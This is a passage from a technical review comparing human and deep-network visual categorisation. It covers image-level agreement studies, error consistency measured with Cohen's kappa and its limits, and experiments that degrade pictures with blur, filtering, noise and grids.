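Image-level comparisons are demanding, and researchers who first average over groups of pictures often find much closer agreement. Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues (2016), in *Humans and Deep Networks Largely Agree on Which Kinds of Variation*, tested 89 people on computer-generated images of cars, ships, motorcycles and animals. The objects varied in size, position, rotation within the picture plane and rotation in depth, which turns a different side towards the viewer. In the main experiments, each picture appeared for 25 ms, with an SOA of 50 ms.

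The researchers held one type of variation constant at a time to find out which made the pictures hardest to categorise. With no rotation in depth, people did about 20 percentage points better on the hardest pictures with natural backgrounds. Rotation in depth was the hardest variation, followed by size, rotation in the plane and position.

AlexNet and VGG19 were more accurate than people, but the same variations were hard for both. The networks tolerate changes in position because their filters slide across the image. Rotating an object in depth or changing its size alters what the picture shows of it, or how much, which makes it harder for any observer to categorise.

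The main comparison used average accuracies for 16 combinations of four conditions and four difficulty levels. More variation makes recognition harder for almost any system, so a positive correlation across these averages is a weak test. It also doesn't show whether people and networks failed on the same pictures within a combination. Kheradpisheh and colleagues note that people and networks could have similar difficulties without using similar methods.

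Greene (2013), in *Statistics of high-level scene context*, shows how much the level of averaging can change the result. She and three assistants outlined and named 48,167 objects in 3,499 photographs of 16 kinds of place. She then reduced each photograph to six numbers, such as how many objects it contained, their average size and how regularly they were spaced. Her model, a linear classifier rather than a deep network, used these numbers to name the kind of place. It was right on 61% of pictures, compared with about 6% for guessing.

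She then compared the classifier's confusions with those of people in an experiment by Kadar and Ben-Shahar, who had shown masked pairs of scenes and asked whether both belonged to the same category. For specific categories, such as kitchen or forest, the two patterns of confusion were unrelated (correlation 0.04). When she averaged over broad categories (indoor, urban and natural), the correlation was 0.79.

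Greene takes the higher figure, 0.79, as support for the idea that people form a first impression of a scene from statistics like these. But a confusion table for three broad categories has at most nine cells, and only six of those are errors, so the figure is based on very few numbers. Even at this broad level, about 27% of the classifier's errors confused indoor and outdoor scenes, which people hardly ever do.

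Rajalingham and colleagues measured agreement at several levels in one experiment, with over a million trials. They placed 3D models of 24 objects, at random sizes, positions and angles, on unrelated photographic backgrounds. People saw each picture for 100 ms, then chose between two objects. For the image-level comparison, they focused on 240 of the pictures and collected about 1,424 answers to each, which reduced the error on a score to about 1 percentage point. They also tested five macaque monkeys, five more people who each did tens of thousands of trials, and several networks trained on ImageNet, of which Inception-v3 agreed best with people.

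They first compared how well each observer could tell apart every pair of objects. People, monkeys and networks all often confused camels with dogs, for instance. Then they scored single pictures and subtracted the average score for the object shown, so a picture counted as hard only if it was harder than other pictures of the same object. All the values below are corrected for noise and measure agreement with the main group of 1,472 people.

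| What the researchers compared | Networks | Five monkeys | Five other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of objects | above 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Single pictures | 0.62 (Inception-v3) | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Single pictures against each wrong answer | 0.53 (Inception-v3) | 0.75 | 0.77 |

The networks agreed with people at least as well as the monkeys did on pairs of objects, but the best network was clearly behind the monkeys on single pictures. When the values are squared, Inception-v3 accounts for about 38% of the repeatable differences between pictures of the same object, and the monkeys account for about 59%.

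Rajalingham and colleagues tried to make Inception-v3 agree better with people. They blurred its input outside the centre to imitate the eye, changed the classifier on top, gave that classifier more training pictures, and retrained the network on millions of generated pictures like those in the test. None of these changes significantly improved agreement on single pictures, and training only on generated pictures reduced it.

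Networks with quite different designs also deviated from people in much the same way, sharing about 70% of the repeatable variation in their deviations. Random quirks of one network could not produce this pattern, so the likelier causes are things the networks have in common, such as their training pictures. Changing those pictures altered the deviations more than changing the design did.

### What newer networks have changed

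Among the networks trained on ImageNet, Rajalingham and colleagues found that the more accurate ones agreed better with people about single pictures, with a correlation of 0.97 between accuracy and agreement. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, tested whether this continues with larger networks and more training data. They trained over 600 networks, including transformers, and compared them with primate answers to the same 240 pictures. Agreement kept rising with the amount of computation C spent on training, along the curve

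agreement = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

The curve approaches perfect agreement, but its exponent is so small that halving the remaining gap takes about 100,000 times as much computation. Gokce and Schrimpf caution that such curves may not hold outside the range they tested.

In the same networks, agreement with recordings from the visual cortex levelled off at about 0.48. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) found a similar plateau across eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people. So as networks get larger, their answers become more like people's, but their agreement with brain recordings does not improve to the same degree.

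These results seem at odds with those of Eberhardt and colleagues, who found less agreement in the most accurate layers. But the 2016 study compared layers within a network, while the later studies compared whole networks. The generated pictures, with their odd angles and misleading backgrounds, also left the 2018 networks more room for error than animal photographs did. Together these findings make it more likely that the fall in agreement in 2016 came partly from top layers that were almost perfect on easy pictures. Rajalingham and colleagues took the networks' answers only from the last layer of features and did not test whether an earlier layer would have agreed better with people.

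Serre, who worked on the 2016 study, still sees the most accurate networks moving away from human vision. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, compared the parts of a picture that people mark as important for recognising an object with the parts that most affect a network's decision. The match improved with accuracy up to a point, then dropped steeply in the best networks. Training a network to rely on the parts people marked made its decisions more like theirs. Linsley and colleagues also acknowledge that networks' patterns of errors became more human-like as accuracy improved, so a network can agree with people about which pictures are hard while using different parts of them.

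*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) applies a similar idea to brain recordings by correlating decision scores picture by picture. Scores from two monkeys' visual areas correlated at about 0.57. The study also tested networks trained on picture collections much larger than the usual version of ImageNet, and concludes that deep networks and brains diverge.

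Training on language may also matter. *How monkeys carve up the visual world*, a commentary on experiments by Zhang and colleagues, describes monkeys that learned to sort pictures by rules such as indoor or outdoor. Across all the tasks, the monkeys behaved most like networks trained on pictures alone, and people behaved more like networks trained to match pictures with text. The monkeys could sort indoor from outdoor scenes, but they failed to apply a rule about Eastern and Western cultural objects to new pictures, a task people did well.

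## Comparing errors one trial at a time

A difficulty score pools many people's answers to a picture, so it can't show whether a network makes the same errors as any one person. To test that, researchers compare one person with one network on the same pictures and count the trials on which both were right or both were wrong. The raw count is misleading unless they allow for agreement by chance.

### Agreement by chance

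Suppose a person and a network are each right on 95 of 100 pictures. Even if they never miss the same picture, they agree on 90, because they disagree only on the ten that one of them missed. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) uses this example to explain why raw agreement is so uninformative.

Researchers therefore work out how often two observers would agree if their errors were unrelated. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, both are right with probability p₁p₂ and both are wrong with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), so:

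expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Two observers who are each 95% correct would agree by chance on 0.9025 + 0.0025, or 0.905, of the pictures, so agreement on 90 pictures in 100 is slightly below chance.

Geirhos and colleagues compare the two figures with Cohen's kappa (κ), which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 to measure how well two judges agree:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

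The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is its maximum possible value. κ is 1 if two observers are right and wrong on exactly the same trials, 0 if they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative if they agree less often. κ is called error consistency when it is applied to right and wrong answers in this way.

If two observers each miss 10 pictures in 100, their expected agreement is 0.82. If they have one miss in common, they agree on 82 pictures and κ is 0. With five misses in common, they agree on 90 and κ is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44.

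κ ignores which wrong answer an observer gave. In a task with many categories, two observers can both miss a cat when one answers "dog" and the other "chair". Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, therefore add a stricter measure, the share of jointly missed pictures on which both gave the same wrong answer. In a yes-or-no task that share is always 100%, because there is only one wrong answer to give.

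κ is also related to the difficulty of the pictures. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how vision models group the parts of a picture, shows that a model's average κ with a group of people equals

κ = 2 × Cov(m, p) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here m is 1 for each picture the model got right and 0 for each it got wrong, p is the share of people who got that picture right, and Cov is the covariance, which is large when m and p rise and fall together. A network therefore has a high κ if it succeeds on the pictures most people get right and fails on those most people miss. The correlations used by Eberhardt and colleagues rest on the same idea but also take into account how far the network was from changing its answer.

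### The limit set by unequal accuracy

Eberhardt and colleagues did not calculate κ, but their results show how a difference in accuracy limits it. People were right on 77.4% of trials and the retrained network on 97.0%. Over 1,000 trials, a person would therefore make 226 errors and the network 30. Even if all 30 of the network's errors were on pictures the person also got wrong, the two would disagree on the other 196, so they could agree on at most 804.

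Expected agreement is 0.774 × 0.97 + 0.226 × 0.03, or 0.758. The highest possible κ is (0.804 − 0.758) / (1 − 0.758), or only about 0.19, even though every network error is then also a human error. The lowest possible κ is about −0.06, which occurs if the two never miss the same picture.

Two observers with accuracies p₁ and p₂ can agree on at most a fraction 1 − |p₁ − p₂| of trials. The table shows this limit for a person who is right 77.4% of the time.

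| Network's accuracy | Expected agreement | Highest possible agreement | Highest possible κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.664 | 0.974 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.719 | 0.874 | 0.55 |
| 95% | 0.747 | 0.824 | 0.31 |
| 97% | 0.758 | 0.804 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0.774 | 0.774 | 0 |

A perfect network has a κ of 0 with any person who makes errors. The two agree only on the trials the person gets right, so their observed agreement equals the person's accuracy, and the formula for expected agreement gives the same value. If both observers are perfect, κ is undefined.

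A κ of 0.15 would therefore be close to the maximum for the network at 97%, but very low for one at 80%. In a comparison of a network's layers by κ, the most accurate layers would have the lowest maximum. This limit can't explain the fall in agreement that Eberhardt and colleagues found in the top layers, because their correlations compare how pictures rank, not how often answers match.

### The comparisons of 2020

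Geirhos and colleagues applied κ to an existing object-recognition experiment. People saw each picture for 200 ms, four times as long as in Eberhardt and colleagues' experiment, and chose among 16 categories, such as car, dog and chair. The experiment did not include yes-or-no questions about scenes.

Ten people and 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet classified the same three kinds of altered picture: 160 line drawings, 160 black silhouettes and 1,280 "cue conflict" pictures, which combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. For the cue conflict pictures, the correct answer was the shape.

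The networks' errors were more consistent with one another than people's were, on all three kinds of picture. The highest κ, 0.793, was between two networks of different designs, one with 121 layers and one with 18. Between networks and people, κ rose with the networks' accuracy on ImageNet for silhouettes, but for line drawings and cue conflict pictures it was close to zero and did not rise with accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very likely use different strategies.

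They also tested CORnet-S, a recurrent network whose designers had described it as the best current model of the part of the visual cortex that recognises objects. On the cue conflict pictures, its κ with people averaged 0.066, compared with 0.068 for ResNet-50, a standard feedforward network, and 0.080 for AlexNet, from 2012. The κ between people was 0.331. Between CORnet-S and ResNet-50 it was 0.711, so adding recurrence had barely changed which pictures the network got wrong. The recurrent network that Karapetian and colleagues tested predicted people's response times somewhat better than a feedforward one did, but a network can get better at predicting response times without making errors more like people's.

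Unequal accuracy explains part of these low values. On line drawings, people were right about 87% of the time and the networks about 23%. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, which re-examined these data, derives a general limit for two observers whose accuracies differ by d:

κ ≤ (1 − d)² / (1 + d²)

ResNet-50 named the right shape in only 18% of the cue conflict pictures. With an accuracy gap of 64 percentage points, κ can't exceed 0.09, so a value close to zero was almost certain. Given the ten people's published accuracies, ResNet-50's κ with them could have averaged at most about 0.12, and its actual average of 0.068 is more than half of that. The accuracy gap was much smaller for silhouettes, the only kind of altered picture for which κ was not close to zero.

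The networks are still poor models of human vision. A network that recognises only a quarter of the line drawings that people recognise easily is clearly doing something different. The accuracies alone show this, and κ adds little.

### κ as the share of copied answers

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) offers a more concrete way to read κ. In its model, a network copies whether a person was right or wrong on some trials, and its results on all other trials are independent of the person's. If the two have equal accuracy, κ equals the share of copied trials, so a κ of 0.3 corresponds to copying 30% of the person's results.

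κ equals the share of copied trials only when the network and the person are equally accurate. Suppose the person is right on 77.4% of trials and the network on 97%. The person errs on 22.6% of the trials the network copies, and the network errs on only 3% of all trials, so it can copy the person on at most 13% of trials (13% of 22.6% is about 3%). κ is then 0.19, as before, rather than 0.13.

Klein and colleagues show that the two figures match again if the person is right on exactly half the trials, whatever the network's accuracy. They therefore recommend pictures hard enough that people score 50%. The advice suits a task with 16 categories, where guessing gives about 6%. In a yes-or-no task, guessing gives 50%, so people who score 50% have probably not seen anything useful.

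### How uncertain κ is

Earlier papers usually reported κ as a single number. Klein and colleagues estimate its uncertainty by bootstrapping. They draw N trials at random from the original N, with repeats allowed, and recalculate κ. They repeat this many times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. A wide range means that a different sample of pictures could easily have given a different κ.

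The ranges are wide. For two observers with a true κ of 0.5, the range with 400 trials is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the difference between people and networks in the 2021 study. When accuracy is close to 100% and there are few trials, the estimates are also too low, because in some of the random samples one observer makes no errors, which gives a κ of 0.

Klein and colleagues then re-examined the 2021 study, which had compared people with 52 models on pictures altered in 17 ways. They still found that people were more consistent with one another than any model was with people. The ranking of the models was much less certain, because each model's range overlapped with those of its neighbours.

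They also measured how much the ranking changed from one random sample to the next, using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of models that keep their order minus the share that swap places. It averaged 0.88, which means that 94% of pairs kept their order on average, not 88% as they interpret it. The broad order is therefore fairly stable, even though neighbouring models can't be told apart.

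Brain-Score, a public ranking of models by how closely they resemble the brain, uses the same human data as one of its tests. In both rankings, the model with the highest κ was a vision transformer trained with CLIP, a method for matching pictures with captions. In Brain-Score, any of the top ten models could have been second-best. Klein and colleagues did not have the models' individual answers for that ranking, so they simulated them from the published scores.

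They advise researchers to collect at least 1,000 trials per observer, aim for about 75% accuracy and stay below 90%, and report a range with every κ. In the animal task of Eberhardt and colleagues, people's accuracy was close to the recommended level, but the network's was far above it.

Each person also did too few trials. A session had 300, which is typical of online studies, and the deadline removed 13.7% of them, leaving about 259. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so if 400 trials give a range of 0.2, 259 give about 0.25 and 1,000 about 0.13. At the pace of that experiment, 1,000 trials would take each person 67 to 100 minutes. Averaging κ over everyone who saw the same 300 pictures would reduce the effect of individual slips, but the result would still depend on those pictures.

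### Results for newer models

More recent models agree more with people. *LAION-C* (2025), a set of distorted images designed to be hard for models trained on very large web datasets, reports κ values from 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people.

Xu, Dickens and co-authors regrouped the altered pictures of the 2021 study by how difficult they were for people, instead of by type of distortion. Models trained on both pictures and text agreed with people most reliably. Convolutional networks agreed with people better than transformers did on moderately difficult pictures but worse on very difficult ones, where the convolutional networks' κ fell to almost zero for some distortions. People still agreed with one another more than any model agreed with them. The researchers left the hardest pictures out of the comparison because people were only guessing on them and their κ with one another fell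 sharply.

A model can also raise its κ by losing an advantage over people. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the pictures before giving them to a CLIP model, without retraining it, and κ rose from 0.28 to 0.37. They point out that a model needs roughly human accuracy to reach the highest possible κ. A model that becomes more accurate than people on the distorted pictures therefore can't also reach the highest κ.

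The human level that a model has to reach also depends on the task. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, κ averaged 0.489 across the 45 possible pairs of ten people, but individual pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. The strongest models agreed with the group about as well as the most typical people did. With a spread that wide, the result of comparing a network with only two or three people could depend heavily on which people were chosen.

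### People do not always agree with themselves

Unlike a network, a person may answer "animal" the first time a picture appears and "no animal" the next, because of a lapse of attention or a lucky guess. This variation lowers κ, even between two people who see in exactly the same way.

Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Decision-margin consistency*, measured the size of the effect. They repeated the line-drawing experiment online with 45 people and a 50 ms exposure, showing each person the same pictures twice. People were right on 80% of trials. The κ between a person's first and second answers to the same pictures was only 0.54, and the κ between two different people was 0.31.

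For single answers to the line drawings, the correlation between two people was 0.33, and the correlation between one person's two attempts was 0.55. The noise correction that Rajalingham and colleagues used divides the first by the second, which gives 0.60. Two people therefore find the same drawings hard much more often than their single answers suggest.

The correction raises networks' correlations much less, because it divides a network's correlation with a person only by the square root of 0.55, or 0.74. If people were equally noisy on the cue conflict pictures, the value of 0.068 for ResNet-50 would rise only to about 0.09, so noise in people's answers can't explain results that low.

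Guessing lowers κ more in a yes-or-no task than in one with many categories, because guesses are right half the time. Suppose two people recognise the same 54.8% of pictures and guess independently on the rest. Each is right on 77.4% of trials, as in the animal experiment, but κ between them is only about 0.35. With 16 categories and the same accuracy, κ would be about 0.92, because both would nearly always guess wrong.

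Real answers are rarely pure knowledge or pure guesswork, but data from Kang and colleagues suggest that guessing does lower κ. On their two-option questions, the κ between one person and the majority of the others was 0.63 when people saw the question first and had unlimited viewing time. It was 0.37 when they saw the picture for 80 ms and then the question. The best models reached about 0.4. A low κ in a rapid yes-or-no task is therefore hard to interpret without the κ between people for the same pictures and exposure time.

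### Decision-margin consistency

Alvarez and Konkle propose replacing right-or-wrong scores with a measure of how easy each decision was. For a network, they take the output for the correct category, subtract the highest output for any wrong category, and divide by √2. This decision margin is the distance from the point at which the network would have changed its answer. A person's margin can't be observed, so Alvarez and Konkle instead use the share of correct answers to the picture across many people. Decision-margin consistency is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of values.

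They estimate the noise ceiling by correlating two halves of the participants, then adjust this estimate upwards because each half holds only half the data. In their own experiment, average scores for the first and second showings of the pictures correlated at 0.937, even though single answers were unreliable.

They then applied the measure to the line drawings, silhouettes and cue conflict pictures from 2020. Agreement between people rose so much that it exceeded agreement between networks, reversing the earlier result. Agreement between networks and people rose only slightly. The gap between people and networks is larger by this measure than by κ.

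The measure is very close to the image-level correlation of Eberhardt and colleagues, and it also does not show how individuals respond. Alvarez and Konkle accept this limitation. They calculate that if a person gets a picture right 75% of the time, estimating that figure to within 5 points would take about 300 repeats, and the person would start to remember the picture after a few showings. They suggest modelling the average person first, and showing every picture at least twice to measure the noise.

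### Decision variable correlation and shared leanings

κ can also be too high. Suppose two observers in an animal task both lean towards "animal". Each is right on 95% of the animal pictures and 65% of the others, or 80% overall. Within each group of pictures their errors are unrelated. They still agree on 72.5% of trials, because both make most of their errors on the pictures without animals. Expected agreement at 80% accuracy is 68%, so κ is 0.14. Their errors overlap because of a shared leaning, and not because they find the same animals hard to see. Researchers can check for this by calculating κ separately for pictures with and without the target.

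*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* avoids the problem by comparing the evidence behind the answers, because a leaning towards one category moves only the cut-off for choosing it. The researchers take the activity that each picture produces in a network or a brain, find the direction that best separates two categories, and measure how far along it each picture lies. They then correlate these values between two observers, correcting for noise. When they shifted both observers' cut-offs the same way in a simulation, κ changed a great deal but the correlation stayed the same.

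With this method, 43 networks trained on ImageNet had an average correlation of 0.29 with two monkeys, against 0.57 between the monkeys. The networks were no more like one another than the monkeys were, which contradicts the 2020 result. The researchers trace that difference to the readout. Geirhos and colleagues had averaged the probabilities of all the ImageNet categories within each of the 16 broad ones, which they describe as optimal. The re-analysis found that this made the networks overuse some answers and so share errors. When the researchers trained a new classifier on the line drawings instead, the high κ between networks disappeared.

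Removing both problems therefore changes some of the 2020 findings. Networks' errors are not unusually alike, and their κ with people was low partly because their accuracy was low. Networks still resemble monkeys less in their errors than monkeys resemble each other.

That last finding depends on recordings from 100 neurons in each of two monkeys, which looked at the pictures without having to categorise them. The method also assumes that the brain reads out its own activity in the best possible way. Such recordings are rarely possible in people, but an earlier version of the method, by Sebastian and Geisler (2018), needs only the observers' choices. It works only for tasks with two options, so it would suit animal detection.

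### Networks that differ only in their random start

Training starts from random weights, and networks of the same design can behave differently if they start from different weights. Yet studies often use a single trained copy to represent the whole design.

For *Large behavioral differences among deep neural networks that share the same architecture*, Fung, Ratan Murty and Rahnev (2025) trained many copies of several network designs. Copies of the same design had the same training and differed only in their random start, and they reached similar accuracy on held-out pictures. The tasks were sorting objects into 16 categories, recognising digits, and judging which way a striped pattern tilted. For each task, they trained as many copies as there were people in an existing human experiment, between 20 and 60.

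On new pictures, some copies were reliably more accurate than others or favoured certain answers. The researchers also compared the copies picture by picture on accuracy, confidence, bias towards certain answers and response time. The average correlation between copies ranged from 0.203 to 0.836 depending on the measure, but the conference abstract reporting these results doesn't specify which measures had the low values.

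If one trained copy of a network design has a κ of 0.25 with people and one copy of another design has 0.30, the difference may come from their random starting weights. Klein and colleagues' bootstrap doesn't capture this variation, because it resamples the trials but keeps the same network. Researchers who want to draw conclusions about a design have to train several copies of it, just as they test several people.

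### Shared errors and shared strategies

Geirhos and colleagues argue that similar errors are necessary for a shared strategy but do not prove one. They give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two programs that sort a list by different steps but always produce the same result. Similarly, a person and a network could misclassify the same pictures for different reasons.

The pictures can cause some of the overlap in errors. If leaves hide most of a bird, any observer is likely to miss it. A few wrong labels can also raise κ considerably. Suppose two observers each judge 95% of pictures correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, but 2% of the pictures have the wrong label. On those pictures, both observers usually give the true answer and are marked wrong, which raises κ from 0 to about 0.25. Checking the labels by hand, as Eberhardt and colleagues did, is therefore even more important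 for comparing errors than for measuring accuracy.

Kang and colleagues use a stricter test than chance agreement. They group the pictures by how hard people found them, then shuffle which ones a model got right within each group. The shuffled model has the same accuracy and still does worse on hard pictures, but any finer match with people is gone. If the real model matches people better than its shuffled version does, it shares more with them than a general tendency to do worse on hard pictures. Most of the models that process the picture and question together passed the test, including all the strongest, but passing is not evidence of a shared mechanism.

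The other half of the argument, that different errors show different strategies, works for observers whose answers depend only on their strategy. But two people who see identically and guess on hard pictures can have a κ of 0.35, and a perfect network has a κ of 0 with everyone. A low κ is good evidence of different strategies only if the two accuracies are similar, there are enough errors to compare, and people agree with one another clearly more than they agree with the network.

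## Altering the pictures to see what information is used

Comparing errors can show that a person and a network miss different photographs, but not what information each relies on. To find that out, researchers remove or damage one kind of information in the photographs, such as colour, fine detail or scene layout, and measure how much accuracy people and networks lose. If both rely on the same information, removing it should reduce their accuracy about equally. If blur lowers the network's accuracy by 30 percentage points and people's by only five, the network was probably relying on detail that people can do without.

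An alteration can also sharply reduce accuracy by adding something unfamiliar, rather than by removing information. Thin lines drawn across a photograph of a kitchen hide very little of it, but a network trained on clean photographs has had no training with such lines. Researchers can test this by training the network on altered pictures. If its accuracy recovers, the pictures still held enough information, but the network had not learned to use it under those conditions.

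Equal drops in accuracy can also be misleading. Strong enough noise reduces any observer to guessing, so a person and a network may do equally badly even if they use quite different methods.

### Indoor or outdoor

Tadros, Cullen and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Neural Network Scene Classification from Degraded Images*, asked whether a scene was indoors or outdoors. They took 200 photographs from Places-205, a large collection of labelled scenes. Half showed indoor places such as kitchens and museums, and half showed outdoor places such as coasts and highways. They altered each photograph in 34 ways:

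- They blurred it at seven strengths.
- They mixed it with random noise at four strengths.
- They cut it into square blocks, from 2 to 128 pixels wide, and shuffled the blocks. They did this once with lines around the blocks and once without.
- They drew a grid over it in the picture's average colour, with lines one pixel wide and 2 to 128 pixels apart.
- They turned it grey, or inverted its colours.

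The 207 participants, recruited online, saw each scene once, in a version chosen at random. They had no time limit, so the study concerns scene categorisation in general, not rapid categorisation.

The researchers tested two convolutional networks, neither trained on altered pictures. PlacesNet has AlexNet's design and was trained to recognise the 205 kinds of place. The researchers counted its answer as "indoor" if at least three of its five most likely categories were indoor. InOutNet was a slimmer version that they trained on 1.4 million photographs to classify pictures only as indoor or outdoor. For comparison, they also trained two simple classifiers, one using the 512 gist numbers that Sofer and colleagues used to measure difficulty, and the other using only a picture's average hue, saturation and brightness.

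| Observer | Original pictures | All 7,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People | 99.3% | 87.0% |
| PlacesNet | 98.5% | 74.1% |
| InOutNet | 98.0% | 76.3% |
| Gist classifier | 88.0% | 63.5% |
| Average-colour classifier | 69.0% | 67.6% |

People lost about 12 points and the networks 22 to 24. The size of that difference depends on the mix of alterations. For example, seven of the 35 versions of each scene had a grid, which had almost no effect on people. With fewer grid pictures, the networks' average would have been closer to the human one.

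The networks handled widely spaced grid lines, but their accuracy dropped once the lines were about 32 pixels apart for PlacesNet and 16 for InOutNet. The filters in their first layer are 11 pixels wide, so at fine spacings nearly every filter had a line crossing it. Tadros and colleagues suggest that people may use feedback from later visual areas to discount the lines. Their participants had plenty of time for feedback, so the experiment can't show whether people would do as well after a 50 ms glimpse. The grids also clearly fit the second explanation, because they added unfamiliar edges while leaving most of the scene visible at all but the finest spacings.

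With heavy blur, the networks became strongly biased. At the highest blur strengths, InOutNet confidently classified every picture as outdoors, although its training set had equal numbers of indoor and outdoor pictures. Tadros and colleagues suspect that the lack of medium-sized detail acts as a cue for open spaces. The people in their experiment stayed fairly unbiased, but those in Fei-Fei and colleagues' experiment, who had only 40 ms to see each picture, also tended to mistake indoor pictures for outdoor ones. The networks' bias might therefore seem less strange when compared with the responses of people who had only a glimpse.

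The average-colour classifier did better than both people and the networks on the most heavily blurred and scrambled pictures. The overall colour of a picture still carries some information about indoor and outdoor scenes, and neither people nor the networks made full use of it.

Tadros and colleagues also checked whether people and networks gave the same answers to the same pictures. They divided the observed agreement by the agreement expected by chance from the two accuracies, so a ratio of 1 means agreement at chance level. Over all 7,000 pictures, the networks agreed with people more than chance predicts, but fell well short of the ceiling the researchers calculated. That ceiling is too high, because it ignores the fact that two observers with different accuracies can't agree on every picture. PlacesNet and people could agree on at most 87.1% of pictures, against 67.8% by chance, so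 the highest possible ratio is about 1.28, not 1.47.

Part of the agreement across all the pictures may exist only because people and networks both did worse on the most damaged versions. When the researchers analysed each type and strength of alteration separately, agreement was often no better than between two unrelated observers. Even the two networks, which were trained on the same photographs, classified moderately scrambled pictures quite differently.

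### Animals and vehicles in coarse or fine detail

A photograph contains coarse patterns, such as the dark mass of a cat against a wall, and fine ones, such as its whiskers. Vision scientists describe how coarse or fine a pattern is by its spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles that fit across the picture. A low-pass filter keeps the coarse patterns and removes the fine ones, which blurs the picture. A high-pass filter does the reverse and leaves something like a faint line drawing.

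In *Do Humans and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Use Visual Information Similarly*, De Cesarei, Cavicchi and colleagues (2021) applied both filters to 576 colour photographs of animals and vehicles. They also scrambled the phase of some pictures, which keeps the amount of contrast at each scale but shifts the patterns, so outlines disappear.

Fourteen people saw each photograph once, in one of 12 altered versions (three alterations at four strengths). Each picture stayed on the screen for 800 ms, then people chose "animal" or "vehicle" without a deadline. That is long enough for eye movements and feedback processing, so this scene study, too, did not test rapid categorisation.

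The four networks, AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-201, had 8 to 201 layers and had already learned to classify ImageNet pictures. The researchers replaced the top of each network and fine-tuned it on 3,130 more photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it at 15 strengths of each alteration. They defined each observer's threshold as the point at which accuracy reached 80%.

The published filter thresholds appear to be base-2 logarithms, since they fall within the range the researchers tested only if read that way. The table converts them to cycles per picture. It also includes a second test, in which the researchers "whitened" the pictures before giving them to the networks.

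| What the observer needed to reach 80% | People | Networks, ordinary pictures | Networks, whitened pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-pass: detail up to | 11 cycles | 18 to 35 cycles | 24 to 83 cycles |
| High-pass: detail down to | 65 cycles | 11 to 14 cycles | 22 to 38 cycles |
| Phase scrambling: noise tolerated | 58% | 34 to 43% | 29 to 42% |

People did better than the networks with every alteration, and the gap was largest for fine detail. People could still do the task when a high-pass filter had removed everything coarser than about 65 cycles, while the networks needed patterns about five times coarser. With low-pass filters, the networks needed detail only about two or three times finer than people did.

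All four networks had similar trouble with fine detail, regardless of depth. De Cesarei and colleagues considered two explanations. Convolutional networks might lose fine detail as they combine pixels from layer to layer, in which case they would always be poor models of this part of human vision. Alternatively, the cause might be that coarse patterns have much more contrast than fine ones in ordinary photographs.

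Whitening tests the second explanation. It boosts the fine patterns until every scale has about the same contrast, and researchers think the retina and the next stage of the visual pathway do something similar. De Cesarei and colleagues whitened the pictures for both fine-tuning and testing, then compared the networks with the same human data as before.

The networks used fine detail much better when the pictures were whitened. The average gap between their thresholds and people's, measured in standard units, shrank from 22.7 for ordinary pictures to 9.5 for whitened ones. The gap for coarse detail grew from 7.8 to 13.9, and the gap for phase scrambling hardly changed. The sum of the three gaps fell from 37.3 to 31.1, although AlexNet's total rose slightly.

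After whitening, people still needed only detail finer than 65 cycles, while the best network needed detail down to 38. The networks' deficit for fine detail therefore shrank, although De Cesarei and colleagues write that it disappeared. This improvement rules out the idea that convolution inevitably destroys fine detail. Whitening also removed the one case in which all four networks systematically disagreed with people about individual high-pass pictures.

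It's less clear that whitening makes the networks better models of rapid vision. De Cesarei and colleagues mention experiments with pictures that combined the coarse patterns of one scene with the fine patterns of another. People favoured the coarse scene when the picture was shown for 100 ms or less with a mask, and the fine scene when it was shown for about a second. The study's own pictures didn't combine scenes, but a shorter exposure might still have reduced people's advantage over the networks with fine detail, and with it the gap that whitening narrowed.

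### Training on damaged pictures

These studies followed several years of similar work on objects. Tadros and colleagues report that Dodge and Karam tested several networks on poor-quality pictures in 2016. The networks coped with compression and low contrast but did badly with blur and noise. In 2017 Dodge and Karam added human participants, who saw each picture for 100 ms. The networks matched people on clean pictures but fell well behind on blurred and noisy ones, and their errors correlated little with people's. Fine-tuning the networks on damaged pictures narrowed the gap, but people stayed ahead.

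*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos et al., 2018) compared people and networks on a wider range of distortions. Networks trained on one distortion did better than people on that distortion, but the benefit usually did not carry over to others. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, still failed on noise that shifts every pixel's brightness at random, although the two kinds of noise look much alike to people.

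The trained networks succeeded on the noisy pictures, so those pictures must still have contained enough information. The networks failed on the other noise, which suggests that they had learned to handle one particular distortion, whereas people have some general tolerance. Tadros and colleagues similarly conclude that training on damaged pictures can raise a network's accuracy without making its processing more like people's.

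Parde, Zhao and Tong (2026), in *Better Models Through Worse Images*, trained AlexNet and VGG-19 on clean pictures, blurred pictures, noisy pictures (two kinds of noise), or pictures with added snow, fog or rain. They compared the networks with people (20 per condition) on 800 pictures from 16 categories. Each picture started out extremely blurred or noisy and gradually became clearer, and the threshold was the level of damage at which the observer first named the right category.

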